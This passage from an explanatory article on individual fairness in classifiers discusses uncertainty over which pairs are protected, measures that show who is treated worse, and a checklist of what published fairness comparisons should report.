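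Shah also calculates how much further scores may have to move if these judgements are left unsettled. Suppose five people score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and protected pairs may differ by at most 0.05. If a community protects only the pair at 0 and 0.25 and the pair at 0.5 and 0.75, an organisation can comply by moving each score by at most 0.1. The same is true if the community protects only the other two adjacent pairs. If the organisation doesn't know which standard applies and must satisfy both, it has to move at least one score by 0.4.

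Shah adds that compliance depends on which people, attributes and pairs the testers choose. If they compare people only within each community, a classifier could pass while giving everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a score of 1.

### Comparing imperfect classifiers

Even with an agreed metric, every useful classifier may violate the condition somewhere, so an organisation has to choose between imperfect options. Ben-David and colleagues argue that any failure of individual fairness should leave finite evidence, such as a pair of people an investigator can examine. They also argue that measures should have a direction, for example by ranking decisions from worse to better. With such a ranking, if Anna is refused a loan and Ben gets one, Anna is the person with a complaint.

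Sensitivity and the consistency measures treat both members of a pair symmetrically, so they don't show which one was treated worse. Suppose two classifiers each accept one person and refuse the other in 100 pairs, each a similar man and woman. One classifier always refuses the woman, while the other refuses the woman in 50 pairs and the man in the other 50. If the distances and everything else are the same, all these measures give the two classifiers equal scores. Ben-David and colleagues adapt individual measures to show how harm is distributed across subgroups, which would distinguish between the classifiers.

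### What a comparison should report

A published comparison should give enough detail for readers to tell whether the predictions became more alike or the measurement changed. It should state:

- Whether testers measured distances on original or generalised records, and which version the classifier received, ideally with results for the new predictions on both versions.
- Who chose the metric, which attributes it includes, and how testers scaled numbers and encoded categories and bands.
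- The number of neighbours, m, whether they came from the training or test set, and how far away they were.
- Whether the measures used scores or hard labels, and the threshold for any hard labels. Results at nearby thresholds would show whether a gain depends on one cut-off.
- How the software chose between tied neighbours, whether it counted people as their own neighbours, how it handled pairs at distance 0, and what share of neighbours were at that distance.
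- The spread of individual results as well as the average, including the number of people who disagree with most of their neighbours. For sensitivity, this means reporting the pair behind the maximum and some high percentiles.
- Accuracy, the share of people who receive each decision, and the differences between groups, all before and after the change.
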